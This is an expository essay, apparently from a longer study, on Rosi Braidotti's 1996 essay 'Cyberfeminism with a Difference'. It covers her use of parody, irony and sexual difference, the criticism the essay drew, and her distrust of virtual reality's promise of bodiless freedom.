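# Rosi Braidotti's "Cyberfeminism with a Difference" (1996) and her early writing on digital culture

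## What is the essay, and what was it arguing against?

Rosi Braidotti's *Cyberfeminism with a Difference* (1996) is an essay about what computers, virtual reality and cyberspace offered women in the mid-1990s. It belongs to cyberfeminism, the feminist art, theory and activism that developed around computers and networks that decade. Braidotti was also arguing against the mood of the time. She wanted women to take hold of the new technology, but she doubted that it would free anybody by itself and rejected the hope that it would let people leave their bodies behind.

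Braidotti was born in Italy, grew up partly in Australia, trained as a philosopher in Paris and was teaching women's studies at Utrecht University when the essay came out. Her first book, *Patterns of Dissonance* (1991), addressed the awkward fact that philosophers were dismantling the idea of a unified, self-possessed subject just as women were demanding to count as subjects. The introduction to Braidotti and Regan's interview *Our Times Are Always Out of Joint* (2017) calls the book a "balancing act" between the two projects. *Nomadic Subjects* (1994) described the self as always moving between positions yet accountable for the one it speaks from. The essay brings both concerns to digital culture.

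"Cyberfeminism with a Difference" appeared in the "Technoscience" issue of the cultural theory journal *New Formations* (number 29, 1996), directly after the editorial and before articles on artificial life, chaos theory and the rhetoric of "digital Darwin". In their *Editorial* (1996), Jody Berland and Sarah Kember worried that biology and computing were borrowing each other's metaphors so freely that questions of scarcity, inequity and militarisation could be overlooked. They looked to Braidotti for some "much needed optimism". As they saw it, the essay moves from a critique of masculine images of cyberspace to feminist artists and activists, and anticipates a feminist imagination through which women might repossess their own subjectivity. Their reading fits the essay's ending but is rather too hopeful for its middle, where Braidotti expects the technology to widen the gap between the sexes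 in the short run.

Much of the essay's later circulation was outside the journal. Utrecht's women's studies pages carried a free web version, which Yves Cantraine and Anne Smolar used for their undated French translation. UCSB's *Rosi Braidotti* entry in Voice of the Shuttle, an early web directory for the humanities, also pointed readers to the essay. Utrecht University's *Publications* list includes English printings in 1997 and 1998, and then in two anthologies, *Gender Struggles* (2002) and *The Feminism and Visual Culture Reader* (2003). The translations had quite different audiences. The Italian version (1998) came out in connection with the city of Turin's Equal Opportunity Commission, and the Croatian one (1999) appeared in a collection on cyberfeminism. Sarah Bracke and Marleen Johanna Pas translated the essay into Dutch as *Cyberfeminisme met een verschil* (2000), the journal *Debats*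 published a Spanish version (2002), and the Berlin publisher Merve published a German one in 2015.

### The cyberfeminism of the early 1990s

The word "cyberspace" comes from a 1982 short story by William Gibson, where it means a parallel digital world that people enter through their nerves, without their bodies. Susanna Paasonen recounts in *Revisiting cyberfeminism* (2011) that journalists, advertisers and academics took it up during the 1990s for almost anything that happened online. The word was therefore already tied to a fantasy of bodiless existence before feminists began to argue about that fantasy.

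Their common reference point was Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). A cyborg is part organism and part machine. Haraway argued that the boundary between nature and technology had already broken down, so feminists should stop appealing to nature and take responsibility for the mixture. She did not write about cyberfeminism itself. Others made the manifesto cyberfeminism's founding text, and Paasonen notes that, as they did so, its origins in socialist feminism were increasingly overlooked.

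In Adelaide in 1991, four artists, Virginia Barratt, Julianne Pierce, Francesca di Rimini and Josephine Starrs, formed VNS Matrix and put a "cyberfeminist manifesto" on a large billboard. In this short, obscene and funny text, the group call themselves "saboteurs of the big daddy mainframe". They claimed that women could enter the masculine world of computing and disrupt it from within, using jokes and open displays of their sexuality.

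The British theorist Sadie Plant went further, arguing that women and machines have both served as tools of masculine culture. In her account, once machines form networks and begin to organise themselves, their owners lose control of them and, by the same process, of women. She therefore saw digital culture as feminised and emancipation as more or less automatic. Plant even thought that cyberfeminism "may not be feminism at all", since feminist activism looked outdated beside what the machines were doing. Caroline Bassett's phrase "an alliance of women and machines", quoted in NeMe's *Where is Feminism in Cyberfeminism?*, describes the idea well. Paasonen observes that because Plant quickly became the best-known cyberfeminist, complaints about her utopianism turned into complaints about cyberfeminism in general.

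The main text of the essay mentions neither Plant nor VNS Matrix, although its title could easily be read as a reply to Plant. Braidotti cites Haraway with approval and uses "cyber feminists" as a friendly label for artists and activists she admires. She scorns ageing hippies who have swapped drugs for computers, the makers of violent video games, and "cyber-artists and internet addicts" who promise liberation. Paasonen even groups her with Haraway, Plant and VNS Matrix under one meaning of "cyberfeminism", the feminist analysis of how humans and machines relate in a culture full of technology. But Braidotti does disagree with Plant. Plant's view that networks undermine male power on their own leaves feminists little to do except watch, whereas Braidotti's whole argument is that old habits of thought survive new technology and that somebody has to work on them.

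"With a difference" in the title has two senses. It refers to a different version of cyberfeminism, one that doesn't assume a happy ending. It also refers to sexual difference, the concept that sets this version apart, which Braidotti says at the outset will run through every part of her argument.

### Postmodernity, embodiment and sexual difference

"Postmodernity" is one of three terms in the essay that a newcomer could easily misread. Braidotti uses it for a period, the "historical situation of post-industrial societies after the decline of modernist hopes", whereas many writers in the 1990s used it for an architectural style or a set of doctrines about truth. As evidence, she briefly lists several changes. Inner cities have new facades of metal and plexiglass over rotting industrial districts. The economy crosses borders while the nation-state weakens. Migration mixes populations as racism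 rises in the West, a point for which she cites Stuart Hall's 1994 lectures at Harvard. Parts of the rich world come to resemble the poor world that it still exploits. The communist bloc has broken up, and crime makes up a growing share of business. In her account, capital serves no purpose beyond sustaining itself.

Braidotti does not prove any of this, and an economic historian would want figures for most of it. But she puts technology last in her list, after migration, money and the decay of cities, to make it hard for readers to treat cyberspace as a separate realm where those things do not matter.

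"Embodiment" is a harder term. The translators, Cantraine and Smolar, leave it in English in the opening paragraph and later try *incorporation* and *encorporation*. Braidotti calls the body "a surface of inscriptions of social codes", whereas in everyday speech it is a natural object that a person owns. Her examples are Dolly Parton, Elizabeth Taylor, Jane Fonda and Michael Jackson, celebrities whose bodies were conspicuously altered by surgery, silicone and exercise to bring them closer to an external, white American standard of beauty. To be embodied is to live as a subject in a body of this kind, situated, marked by social codes, and able to act from more than one position over time. Biology remains part of this account, but always together with these codes.

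Braidotti describes a paradox that she credits to Michel Foucault. Philosophers no longer believe in a clean split between mind and body, so the body seems to disappear as a distinct natural thing, yet everyone constantly talks about bodies and displays them. Technology makes the paradox easy to see, but she insists that technology did not cause it. She therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks that computers alone created a new kind of human being.

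Braidotti uses "sexual difference" to mean an asymmetry in the positions of men and women, rather than anatomy or a nature particular to women. People asked to picture a voter or a philosopher will often picture a man without noticing that they have pictured a sex at all, while "woman philosopher" needs the extra word. On Braidotti's account, men stand for the human in general and women stand for their sex. Following Simone de Beauvoir, she says that men lose touch with their own bodies because the universal human they represent has no body, while women are so identified with the body that they hardly count as subjects.

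If Braidotti is right about this asymmetry between men and women, the promise of a gender-free world online looks suspicious, because men were already supposed to have the neutral position. Women invited into that position are being asked to give up their own standpoint for one that only passes as neutral. This is a large part of why Braidotti rejects disembodiment. Her inference depends on the asymmetry being as deep as she thinks. A reader who considers it a fading prejudice has less reason to distrust the invitation.

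### Neither euphoria nor nostalgia

Braidotti keeps her distance from both "the euphoria of mainstream postmodernists", who see cyberspace as a chance to take on any body they like, and the "prophets of doom who mourn the decline of classical humanism". Humanism here means the view of Man as a rational, self-governing being, sharply distinct from machines and the measure of everything else.

Braidotti writes that the enthusiasts "seize advanced technology". Cantraine and Smolar translate the verb as *confisquer*, to confiscate, which implies that the enthusiasts have taken ownership and shut others out. The English is looser, since one can also seize an opportunity, but the harsher reading fits her later complaint that cyberspace has become a toy for boys. Their fantasy also conflicts with her account of embodiment, because a body put on in virtual reality would be made of the same social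 codes as the physical one.

Braidotti spends longer on nostalgia in the opening pages, where an endnote, also in the Dutch web edition, cites Fredric Jameson's book on postmodernism. She argues that longing for a better past is a way of avoiding the present. The longing arises from present conditions, from ruined cities and lost certainties, but it is also a denial of them and so cannot help anyone act on them. While people dream of going back, she argues, nobody attends to the passage from a humanist world to a posthuman one, by which she means the condition that follows humanism's decline, and this neglect leaves them hungry for saviours.

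This argument is a little hasty. Someone can believe that a real good has been lost, such as a reasonably secure public sphere, and want it rebuilt without denying anything about the present. Braidotti makes a better argument a few pages later, where she asks, in effect, whose loss it was. The old certainties included masculine authority, compulsory heterosexuality and the "eternal feminine", and they had weighed on women for centuries. "Speaking as a woman", she finds their collapse "rather a positive thing". A humanist can answer that the ideals were sound but applied too narrowly. But he then has to explain why the narrowness lasted so long, and he can no longer assume that everyone shares his grief.

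Braidotti criticizes the prophets of doom for mourning humanism, and almost at once criticizes mainstream culture because it "refuses to mourn" humanism. The two complaints are consistent only if mourning can mean two things, and the last part of the essay, which discusses burial rites and alludes to Freud, suggests that it does. To mourn properly is to admit that the dead are dead and then go on, whereas the nostalgic person grieves without accepting the loss. Braidotti's position therefore leaves room for sadness about what has gone, and in one passage, written as a dramatic monologue, the speaker openly misses "the sublime".

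Braidotti's alternative to both attitudes begins with an account of technology. Foucault had analysed technology through the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. Braidotti thinks the apparatus has since become far more complicated than surveillance, and borrows Haraway's phrase "the informatics of domination" for it. Technology is now "co-extensive with and inter-mingled with the human". It affects people materially, through equipment and money, and symbolically, through the images and meanings it circulates. Nobody can stand outside it and welcome or refuse it as a whole. She therefore describes herself as moving, already in *Nomadic Subjects*, from technophobia towards a "more technophilic approach", a milder position than love of machines. Because technology is so bound up with human life, it also carries that life's inequalities,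 which the enthusiasts leave out.

Braidotti also concedes that philosophy "lags behind art and fiction", and argues that philosophers should look there for help. Traditional humanists set art against technology, but digital images and computer-aided design had made that division hard to maintain, because both required technical and artistic skill. She therefore turns to artists who work with electronic media and public display, such as Jenny Holzer and Laurie Anderson, and to what she calls "minor" genres, especially science fiction and cyberpunk, the fiction of computer networks, altered bodies and corporate power. She considers science-fiction writers among "the most moral beings left in Western postmodernity", because they take the time to dwell on the death of the humanist ideal, which gets little attention in respectable culture.

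Braidotti was not alone in this view, as Berland and Kember make a similar appeal to artists in their editorial. Still, her judgement is drawn from favourite examples, and her later pages complicate it. When she discusses cyberpunk in detail, she finds it dominated by men and full of dreams about dissolving the body into the network. The genre may face the crisis more honestly than the mainstream does, but its answers are not necessarily useful to women. She relies almost entirely on feminist artists, musicians and writers for answers that are.

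The essay has seven headed parts. After the introduction on postmodernity, Braidotti examines the celebrities in "Post-human bodies" and asks what their wealth and whiteness have to do with their fame. In "The politics of parody" and "The power of irony" she proposes a strategy of repeating feminine roles in exaggerated form, and she uses the monologue to demonstrate irony. "Feminist visions on science fiction" discusses films about monstrous births and machine-made men, and "The cyber imaginary" discusses virtual reality and the stale images of women she finds there. In "The need for new utopias" she returns to sexual difference and the refusal to leave the body, and ends with women dancing through cyberspace as if through a minefield.

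## How is parody supposed to help women in digital culture?

Braidotti offers parody as an answer to a problem that she illustrates with a group of celebrities. *Cyberfeminism with a Difference* asks the reader to imagine a triptych, a three-panel picture like an altarpiece. Dolly Parton stands in the middle as a Southern belle. Elizabeth Taylor is on Parton's right, with Michael Jackson whimpering at Taylor's side. On Parton's left is Jane Fonda, once the star of the science-fiction film *Barbarella*, by then famous for fitness and married to Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. Braidotti calls the group a pantheon of postmodern femininity, on television at any hour from Hong Kong to Sarajevo. They help to sell products, including femininity itself.

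Braidotti doesn't regret that all of these bodies are artificially rebuilt, but she worries about people who conclude that the end of nature is also the end of politics. She rejects Dostoyevsky's line that everything is permitted if God is dead, and argues that people without a fixed essence need political resistance more than ever.

The media also made the stars immensely rich. Braidotti describes money as a stream of data that ends up in "(some of) our bank accounts". This money depends on cheap labour in poor countries and on consumers in rich ones who shop themselves into a stupor. She adds that television trains people to trust sight above touch and hearing. She admires artists such as Catherine Richards and Nell Tenhaaf, who use virtual reality to challenge that habit.

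All of them appear as white, "especially and paradoxically" Jackson. Braidotti recalls that the artist Jeff Koons made a ceramic Jackson, lily-white and holding a monkey, and called it a tribute to the singer's pursuit of a perfect body. She treats Jackson's appearance as one deliberate project, although he had told Oprah Winfrey on television in 1993 that a skin disorder was destroying his pigment. Her point about Koons still holds, because Koons took it for granted that perfection was white.

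Braidotti concludes that "hyper-reality", a world in which images seem more real than what they depict, intensifies class relations and racism. One might have hoped for the opposite, since artificial bodies could in principle let anybody become anything. Her four celebrity examples cannot establish that either has grown worse, but they do suggest how it could happen. When people can alter their bodies, a standard of beauty that used to be out of reach becomes something to work and pay for. The rich can get closer to it, and everyone else can look negligent.

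### Acting "as if"

Braidotti proposes that women go back into the feminine role on purpose. She has already ruled out the more obvious response, which is to refuse these images and present oneself simply as a person, because on her account the supposedly neutral person is a man. Even if a woman gives up femininity, everybody who hires her, films her or sells to her still sees her as a woman.

Parody relies on the difference between actual women and Woman with a capital W, a culture's stock figure of the mother, seductress or blonde. No woman is identical to this figure, but other people see her through it. The parodist acts "as if" Woman were still her place. She knowingly puts on the manner, the clothes or the voice, so she can treat them as costumes, full of history and power but no longer compulsory. Femininity seems natural only while nobody notices the effort behind it, and she makes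 that effort visible by exaggerating it. Both she and her audience will then find it harder to mistake the role for the woman herself, and she has some room to try other ways of acting. Braidotti speaks of "successive repetitions", so she evidently doesn't expect one performance to be enough.

Much of this use of parody comes from the French philosopher and psychoanalyst Luce Irigaray, who called it mimesis. Irigaray thought that women had no ready-made language outside the one in which men had defined them. She deliberately spoke that language, repeating what philosophers had written about the feminine until it began to sound strange. Braidotti values mimesis because it affects a woman's identity (who she takes herself to be), her identifications (the images she has absorbed without choosing them) and her political subjectivity (how she can act politically) together. A good argument might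 change a woman's opinions without changing the images she has absorbed, which is a reason to prefer parody to another treatise.

Sadie Plant, the theorist who expected networks to free women automatically, drew on the same idea. *A report on cyberfeminism 1999* (1999) quotes her suggestion that woman can imitate anything man values, including intelligence and autonomy, and likens this to the Turing machine, which can imitate any other machine. Plant treats imitation as a talent that women share with computers, whereas Braidotti thinks it takes a decision and a good deal of work.

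Braidotti takes her account of repetition from the American philosopher Judith Butler, who argued in *Gender Trouble* (1990) that gender has no original behind it. People become men and women by repeating gestures and habits, under social pressure, until the result looks like an inner nature. A norm that depends on repetition can change when people repeat it differently, as they do in a drag act. Braidotti also repeats Butler's warning that, because everybody repeats gender constantly, repetition has political force only when someone turns it into a position of strength.

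Irigaray's and Butler's ideas are not fully compatible. Taken to its conclusion, Butler's argument unsettles the categories "man" and "woman". Irigaray wanted women to define the feminine for themselves, and Braidotti is closer to Irigaray, describing Woman as a site of "dissidence and resistance" as well as an object of patriarchy. The parodist is supposed to weaken Woman's hold on women while keeping Woman as a base for resistance. This seems workable if the base is only a shared history of being treated as Woman, but anything more is hard to reconcile with the claim that femininity is a costume.

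Braidotti says that for parody to succeed, the performance must be grounded in women's lived experience, stay mobile enough to shift between positions, and be guided by a critical consciousness that aims to subvert the dominant codes. Without these conditions, "as if" can become what psychoanalysts call fetishistic disavowal, in which a person recognises something and denies it at the same time. Braidotti finds this in most discussions of sexual difference by male postmodern thinkers. Such a thinker might, for example, grant that philosophers excluded women and announce that fixed identities are over and everyone is now a little feminine, yet continue to speak for everybody.

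### Luggage carousels and riot girls

The American artist Jenny Holzer puts short sentences, such as "Money creates taste", on the electronic panels that cities normally use for advertising and information. Braidotti especially likes the ones Holzer placed on airport luggage carousels, where passengers might read "Lack of charisma can be fatal" or "What country should you adopt if you hate poor people?"

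A passenger looking up to find her suitcase sees the question about countries, and she trusts the panel because airports use such panels to tell people where to go. The question reads like helpful travel advice, so it takes her a moment to see that it also describes, fairly exactly, how some wealthy people choose where to live. By then she has read it as trustingly as the baggage announcements, and she may start to wonder about other messages in the same official tone. Holzer has kept the equipment, location and manner of public information and changed only the content. The signs meet Braidotti's conditions quite well, since they appear in the middle of ordinary life and their critical aim is plain.

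But nobody in this example repeats a feminine role. Braidotti has stretched "parody" to cover any deliberate misuse of an official form, and she does so again with Barbara Kruger's billboards at busy intersections, which read "We don't need another hero". The wider meaning makes the strategy look safer than it is, because Holzer never has to display a sexist image to attack one.

The riot girls often use parody. Riot grrrl was a feminist punk movement that began in the United States in the early 1990s, with bands such as Bikini Kill and Bratmobile and home-made magazines called zines. *Killing Ourselves is not Subversive* describes how their songs and texts attacked consumer culture and addressed rape, assault and abuse. According to *I Can Sell My Body If I Wanna*, the movement also used consciousness raising, in which women compare experiences and look for the politics in them, and deliberately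 performed shamelessness. Kathleen Hanna, Bikini Kill's singer, performed with the word "slut" written on her stomach. A heckler who wanted to call her that found that she had already used the word, and she had the microphone. The condition that parody draw on lived experience matters a great deal here, because for women in the audience who had been called the same thing, the word referred to something that had happened to them.

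Braidotti uses the name "riot girls" loosely. She groups them with the Guerrilla Girls, masked artists who protest against sexism in the art world, and sees the same spirit in women who write science fiction or play rap. She includes herself too, taking the role of God when she writes, "I want to design the world in my own glorious image". She likes the mixture of anger and fun, and hears it in Bette Midler's boast of being everything "you were afraid your little girl would grow up to be".

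Braidotti calls Midler "that other great simulator". The earlier one was Parton, whose joke that she would have been a drag queen if she hadn't been born a woman opens the section on posthuman bodies. Parton appears in the essay both as an icon of the femininity that women have to contend with and as a comedian who knows that it is a costume. By Braidotti's criteria, only critical consciousness could separate Midler's act from Parton's, and it isn't obvious that Midler has more of it.

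### Irony and the burial of Woman

Irony is one form of the "as if". Braidotti defines it as steady debunking, "a healthy deflation of over-heated rhetoric", and says that this answer to nostalgia "cannot be summarized, it can only be performed". She then performs it in a monologue in which a woman addresses a lover at the end of the world, using language patched together from famous men and at least one famous woman. T. S. Eliot's whimper becomes the buzzing of insects on a wall. The speaker expects to turn into Kafka's beetle and to die after she next tries to copulate. William Blake's question about the tiger's maker becomes one about the lover's "breath-taking dissymetry", and Sylvia Plath's lines on the art of dying become a compliment to him.

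The lover resembles a certain kind of postmodern philosopher. He has declared himself "pure becoming", and the woman tells him that he was only a reflector. The rhetoric grows grander until she remarks that all this talk of death makes her nervous. Then she describes herself plainly, as a mortal being of the female sex who can speak, and finishes, "Just call me - woman." The ordinary word is a relief after the grand rhetoric. Her use of it also illustrates the theory on a small scale, because she accepts the name without claiming that it defines what she is.

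Braidotti doesn't think laughter alone is enough. Near the end of the essay she argues that the new comes from "revisiting and burning up the old", and she calls for rituals of burial and mourning for "the Woman that was". The eternal feminine, she writes, has stuck to women's skins like toxic material and burned into the bone marrow. This is hard to reconcile with the image of femininity as a set of costumes, since costumes can be taken off. Perhaps femininity becomes like a set of costumes only after the work of mourning has succeeded. Braidotti says that feminism has to deal with unconscious desire as well as public life, and she insists that women take the time to do this together. If they hurry, she thinks, the gains of feminism will not have time to take hold in society.

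Her model is Freud's totemic meal, in which people must absorb the dead before they can move to a new order. But in Freud's story, the sons who kill and eat their father then obey him more strictly than before, out of guilt. Repeated rituals of femininity might likewise keep Woman alive. Braidotti doesn't discuss this risk, though she expresses a similar worry in her last sentence, where she hopes that the riot girls will not restore "law and order under the cover of a triumphant feminine".

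### Can the audience tell?

Braidotti's conditions all concern the performer and the performance, so a parody can meet them and its audience can still miss the point. A reader who doesn't recognise Eliot or Plath in her own monologue, for example, may find only the overheated rhetoric that it is meant to deflate.

Paasonen's general objection, which draws on the literary scholar Linda Hutcheon, is that irony means saying one thing and meaning another, so it exists only if somebody recognises it. When the distance between the two meanings disappears, the irony backfires. For example, VNS Matrix's line about the clitoris as a direct line to the matrix works as a joke that embarrasses people in computing who think their culture is sexless, but taken literally it repeats the old belief that women are their anatomy. Yvonne Volkart, a critic sympathetic to cyberfeminism, praised such work for exposing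 the sexual undertones of technology but, as Paasonen reports, also thought that it bordered on mimicry of familiar images. In *The Cyberfeminist Fantasy of the Pleasure of the Cyborg* (2004), Volkart acknowledges that readers could take this kind of imagery for biological determinism.

Eva Grubinger's *Netzbikini* illustrates the difficulty. Visitors to the website could download a bikini pattern, sew the bikini from transparent net fabric and send in a photograph of themselves wearing it, which the site exhibited. *A report on cyberfeminism 1999* describes the project as a parody of buying a bikini. But the site was also a collection of pictures of people in see-through swimwear, and visitors could look at them without noticing the parody.

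The sharpest criticism comes from an ally, Faith Wilding, an artist and a founding participant in the feminist art movement. In *Where is Feminism in Cyberfeminism?*, written after the First Cyberfeminist International in Kassel in 1997, she agrees with Braidotti that the angry, funny work of the "cybergrrls" has produced new images of women, but complains that many of them "unthinkingly" recycle sexist ones. Buxom gun molls, oversexed cyborgs and 1950s Tupperware housewives were favourites, presented without any analysis or new context. Wilding writes that being bad online may bring moments of "iconoclastic delirium" but will not by itself change much.

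Braidotti can reply to the complaint about images that the cybergrrls Wilding describes lack critical consciousness, so their work also fails by the standard of the 1996 essay. This is fair, but if every unsuccessful parody is dismissed as the wrong kind, nothing could ever count against the strategy. The condition is useful only if critical consciousness is visible in the work, for instance in a context that makes a literal reading difficult, as the songs about assault did for the word on Hanna's stomach. The founders of the Old Boys Network, who organised the Kassel meeting, avoided the problem by parodying men. Their name mocks the informal clubs through which powerful men help each other, and it doesn't require a picture of a woman.

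Wilding's other complaint is harder to answer. She asks why so few programmers and systems analysts were women, while women made up most of the chip assemblers and low-skilled operators. She wants theorists to work with artists, but also wants teleworkers and keystrokers to use the networks to compare working conditions and organise. Braidotti knows about the inequality and expects it to grow. However, the strategy she considers most effective is for women to use technology to free the collective imagination from masculine values, which a woman on an assembly line might reasonably find insufficient.

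### When rebellion becomes a product

Rebellious styles also sell, and the shameless, independent woman who makes a good feminist heroine is also a good customer. Paasonen recalls that stickers at Kassel carried the slogan "Suck my code", and that such catchphrases became far better known than the critical work behind them. Julianne Pierce of VNS Matrix reported that some of the feminist "old guard" dismissed cyberfeminism as "a sort of cyberspice", a fashion on the level of the Spice Girls. Riot grrrl was vulnerable to this from the start because, as *I Can Sell My Body If I Wanna* observes, its variety of methods reflected the period's individualism as well as a political commitment to plurality.

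Braidotti knew that this could happen because she had watched it happen to rock music. She mocks the Rolling Stones' endless returns as "geriatrics rock" and notes that the American army used rock as a weapon against Manuel Noriega in Panama City. She is hopeful about the women rappers Salt-N-Pepa but does not explain why their music should escape the same fate.

Parody can also become dated. Paasonen argues that irony reacts to a target and loses force when the target changes. By 2011, jokes about bodiless cyberspace and the dominance of male users were much less effective than in the 1990s. Braidotti offers parody as a cure for nostalgia, but Catherine Richards, one of the virtual-reality artists she admires, had already asked whether radical cyberfeminism would become mere nostalgia if technology really did erase gender. In *Revisiting the Future* (2016), Cornelia Sollfrank described nostalgia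 for cyberfeminism even though gender inequality remained. Sollfrank, a founder of the Old Boys Network, noticed that a revival of cyberfeminism was drawn especially to VNS Matrix's ironic visuals, and complained that the cyborg now stood for the absorption of former countercultures by capital and "techno-science".

Braidotti remained interested in the riot girls. *Rosi Braidotti met Pussy Riot in Oslo* (2014) records that she and Butler met Nadezhda Tolokonnikova and Maria Alyokhina of the Russian protest band Pussy Riot at a symposium in May 2014. Tolokonnikova and Alyokhina had gone to prison for the band's *Punk Prayer*, performed in a Moscow cathedral in 2012. In *Punk Women and Riot Grrls*, Braidotti places the band in a "long and distinguished tradition of feminist politics". The article opens with a participant's remark that being Pussy Riot is like being Batman, because you become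 it when you put on the mask and stop when you take it off. This is a simpler form of the "as if". Balaclavas aren't associated with feminine charm, so the band could use a costume without repeating a stereotype. Braidotti may also have influenced the band, since Buikema and Lykke, in *Transposing NOISE and Voice*, cite Pussy Riot's inspiration as evidence that her voice is still audible.

In *Get a Life!*, a review of Braidotti's *Posthuman Feminism* (2022), Shildrick praises her ability to rethink the significance of her own research. *Posthuman Feminism* places cyberfeminism in a longer history. Its chapter on technology and the body has a section called "Cyberfeminists and Other Bad Girls", just before one on "Gaga Feminism". Braidotti argues in that chapter that mainstream writers on the posthuman lost sight of material bodies, and throughout the book she presents feminists as forerunners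 who deserve more credit. The cover image is by Linda Dement, a digital artist she had quoted in 1996.

The introduction begins with the 1992 exhibition *Post Human*, where a giant figure of a businesswoman in Armani greeted visitors and the themes included surgery, dieting and exercise. Braidotti then turns to Beyoncé, who flashed the word "Feminist" across the stage on her 2013 world tour. She mentions that the Black feminist critic bell hooks objected to the sexualised performances, but she is more struck that such a big star had joined the debate. "What was blasphemy thirty years ago is banality today", she writes. Braidotti was much harder on Fonda. Beyoncé is not white, and she used the screens to name a political commitment, but she is also very rich and the screens are everywhere, which in 1996 had been a large part of the problem.

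Braidotti doesn't see this popularity as a victory. In the same introduction she calls liberal feminism "perfectly attuned to capitalism", and she wants feminists to seek more than equality within the present order. She answers the fear that rebellion ends as merchandise by assuming that the market never completely absorbs a movement for emancipation, however partial, and that some room to intervene always remains. She admits that this room exists only as potential. "The trick", she adds, "is how to activate" these margins.

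## Why does Braidotti distrust virtual reality and the wish to leave the body?

Braidotti wanted women to use the new technology, but she was unimpressed by what other people had made with it. Most of her evidence in *Cyberfeminism with a Difference* comes from films, and the one she discusses most is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality.

A scientist in the film uses drugs and virtual reality to raise the intelligence of Jobe Smith, an intellectually disabled gardener, after trying the treatment on a chimpanzee. Jobe learns quickly, becomes telepathic and takes a lover, Marnie. He brings her into virtual reality to share what he has found there, and the experience destroys her mind. Braidotti calls this scene a "psychic rape". The same machine opens both their minds to a higher power, but Jobe's grows until he resembles a god. He goes on to murder people who mistreated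 him and finally leaves his body for a computer network.

Her summary is accurate in outline. She says the scientist works for NASA, when his employer is a private company with secret military funding, but this error is harmless. More importantly, she leaves out that the scientist redesigns the treatment for Jobe to remove what had made the chimpanzee violent, and that the project's director secretly replaces the new drugs with the chimpanzee's formula. The military is therefore largely to blame for the disaster of Jobe's godhood, and a defender could say that the filmmakers were on Braidotti's side. But the filmmakers could condemn a man's megalomania and still give a woman nothing to do except suffer from it. Marnie's ruin is a stage in Jobe's development, and the scientist's wife drops out of the story in the version shown in cinemas.

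Braidotti is less careful with *Alien* (1979), writing as if the spaceship's computer, which the crew call Mother, laid eggs in people's stomachs. A separate creature does that, and the man it attacks dies when its offspring bursts out of him. Following the critics Barbara Creed and Julia Kristeva, Braidotti thinks that such films play on men's anxiety about the mother, who seems to have power over both life and death. The scene of a man dying as he gives birth fits that reading even though the computer doesn't lay the eggs.

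Braidotti finds the same mother in cyberpunk, where characters dream of dissolving into the Matrix, the global computer network. "Matrix" is Latin for womb, from *mater*, mother, and she reads the dream as a little boy's return to "Big Mama". She argues that women can't easily share it. If the network is a mother, they "want out of it and fast", because they have spent their lives fighting off the maternal ideal. Virginia Woolf had said that a woman who wanted to write must first kill "the angel in the house", the soft, self-sacrificing woman inside her.

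Braidotti names no novels in this passage, and some well-known ones fit her complaint poorly. Case, the hacker in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), despises his flesh, as she would expect. But when an artificial intelligence offers him a simulated life with his dead girlfriend, he goes back to his body. In Pat Cadigan's *Synners* (1991), a man abandons his body for the network, but a woman refuses to give up hers. Cyberpunk writers were already arguing about the fantasy of leaving the body, which supports Braidotti's earlier praise of science fiction more than her complaint.

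The few films Braidotti discusses are enough to show that old ideas about women survived in stories about the newest machines, and that people paid to see them. *The Lawnmower Man* took about 32 million dollars in North America on a budget of 10 million. But because Braidotti chose the films, they can't show how common those ideas were. A film about virtual reality also isn't virtual reality itself, as she half admits when she remarks that its famous images are only computer graphics. And she compares commercial entertainment with the artists she most admires, which favors the artists from the start. A fairer test would be to count how often the old ideas appear in a year's best-selling games, or in all the works in an exhibition of virtual-reality art.

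### The credibility gap

Braidotti concludes from the films that there is a "credibility gap" between the promises of virtual reality and what people get. People were promised a world without gender, but she writes that what they get contains "some of the most banal, flat images of gender identity", and its images of class and race are no better. She criticizes the imagination of the people using the equipment, not the equipment itself, which grew out of training for jet pilots and was already useful to doctors and architects. She worries about programs that would allow "virtual rape and virtual murder", and thinks that pornography has become a general style for displaying power that can be applied to almost any product.

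Sadie Plant would not have found this very troubling. Perlego's *What is Cyberfeminism?* quotes her claim that virtual worlds undermine "two thousand years of patriarchal control". On Plant's view the networks do this by the way they work, whatever pictures people put on them, so sexist pictures don't refute her claim. Braidotti needs the further premise that people learn from images what men and women are, so that a network full of old images helps to keep old relations in place. This is plausible, but she assumes it more than she argues for it. In *A Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism* she later wrote of the "gravitational pull of old and established values", which holds back technologies that could otherwise change a good deal. In other words, the machines have some of the potential that Plant saw in them, but it isn't realised automatically.

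### The argument against disembodiment

Braidotti thinks people should refuse a life free of gender and the body, even if better designers replace the bad images and somebody eventually makes such a life possible. Her argument runs roughly as follows, although she leaves part of the last step unstated.

1. Men pass for human beings in general and, as Beauvoir observed, pay for this with their bodies. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock called the result "abstract masculinity", a masculinity that passes for the universal human standpoint and so loses its link to a particular body.
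2. Women stand for their sex, and they pay with their standing as subjects.
3. Because men and women have lost different things, they need different ways out. Men need to "get real" and accept that each of them is one particular mortal body. Women need to recover their subjectivity by loosening their confinement to the body.
4. A technology that offers everyone an escape from the body therefore offers everyone the condition that men are already in, and calls it freedom. Men stay as abstract as before. Women can become subjects only by resembling them, and anybody who can't or won't do so remains a mere body in the eyes of the rest.

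Braidotti illustrates the men's way out with Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* (1987). Two angels, Damiel and Cassiel, watch over Berlin, hearing everyone's thoughts but touching nothing. Wenders shows the angels' view of the city in black and white. Damiel falls in love with a trapeze artist, Marion, and gives up his immortality. He bleeds, sees colours and drinks his first coffee. Braidotti stresses "the pain of incarnation", but Damiel enjoys nearly all of it, and his pleasure would have supported her argument better, because it gives men a reason to follow him. Marion fits the argument less well, because Damiel becomes human largely for her sake, and so a woman once again represents the body in a story about a man's soul.

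The critic bell hooks also wrote about the film. As Braidotti reports it, hooks wittily criticized its "Teutonic angst" and called the flight from the body a very Western habit, tied to the domination of other peoples. Braidotti agrees, but hooks's point weakens Braidotti's argument more than she acknowledges. If abstract masculinity belonged to the men who ruled the West, most men never had it. Slaveholders and colonial officials treated the men who worked for them as useful or dangerous bodies, so it would be strange to tell those men that they need to become embodied.

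### Why wouldn't leaving the body free women?

Braidotti's own premises seem to imply that if women suffer from too much body, escaping it should suit them better than anyone. The premises give men a good reason to stay out of cyberspace and come down to earth, like Damiel, but on the face of it they give women a reason to enter it. A woman who joined a text-only discussion in 1996 under the name "jk47" could finish an argument without anybody commenting on her looks, and it is hard to see what she lost by doing so.

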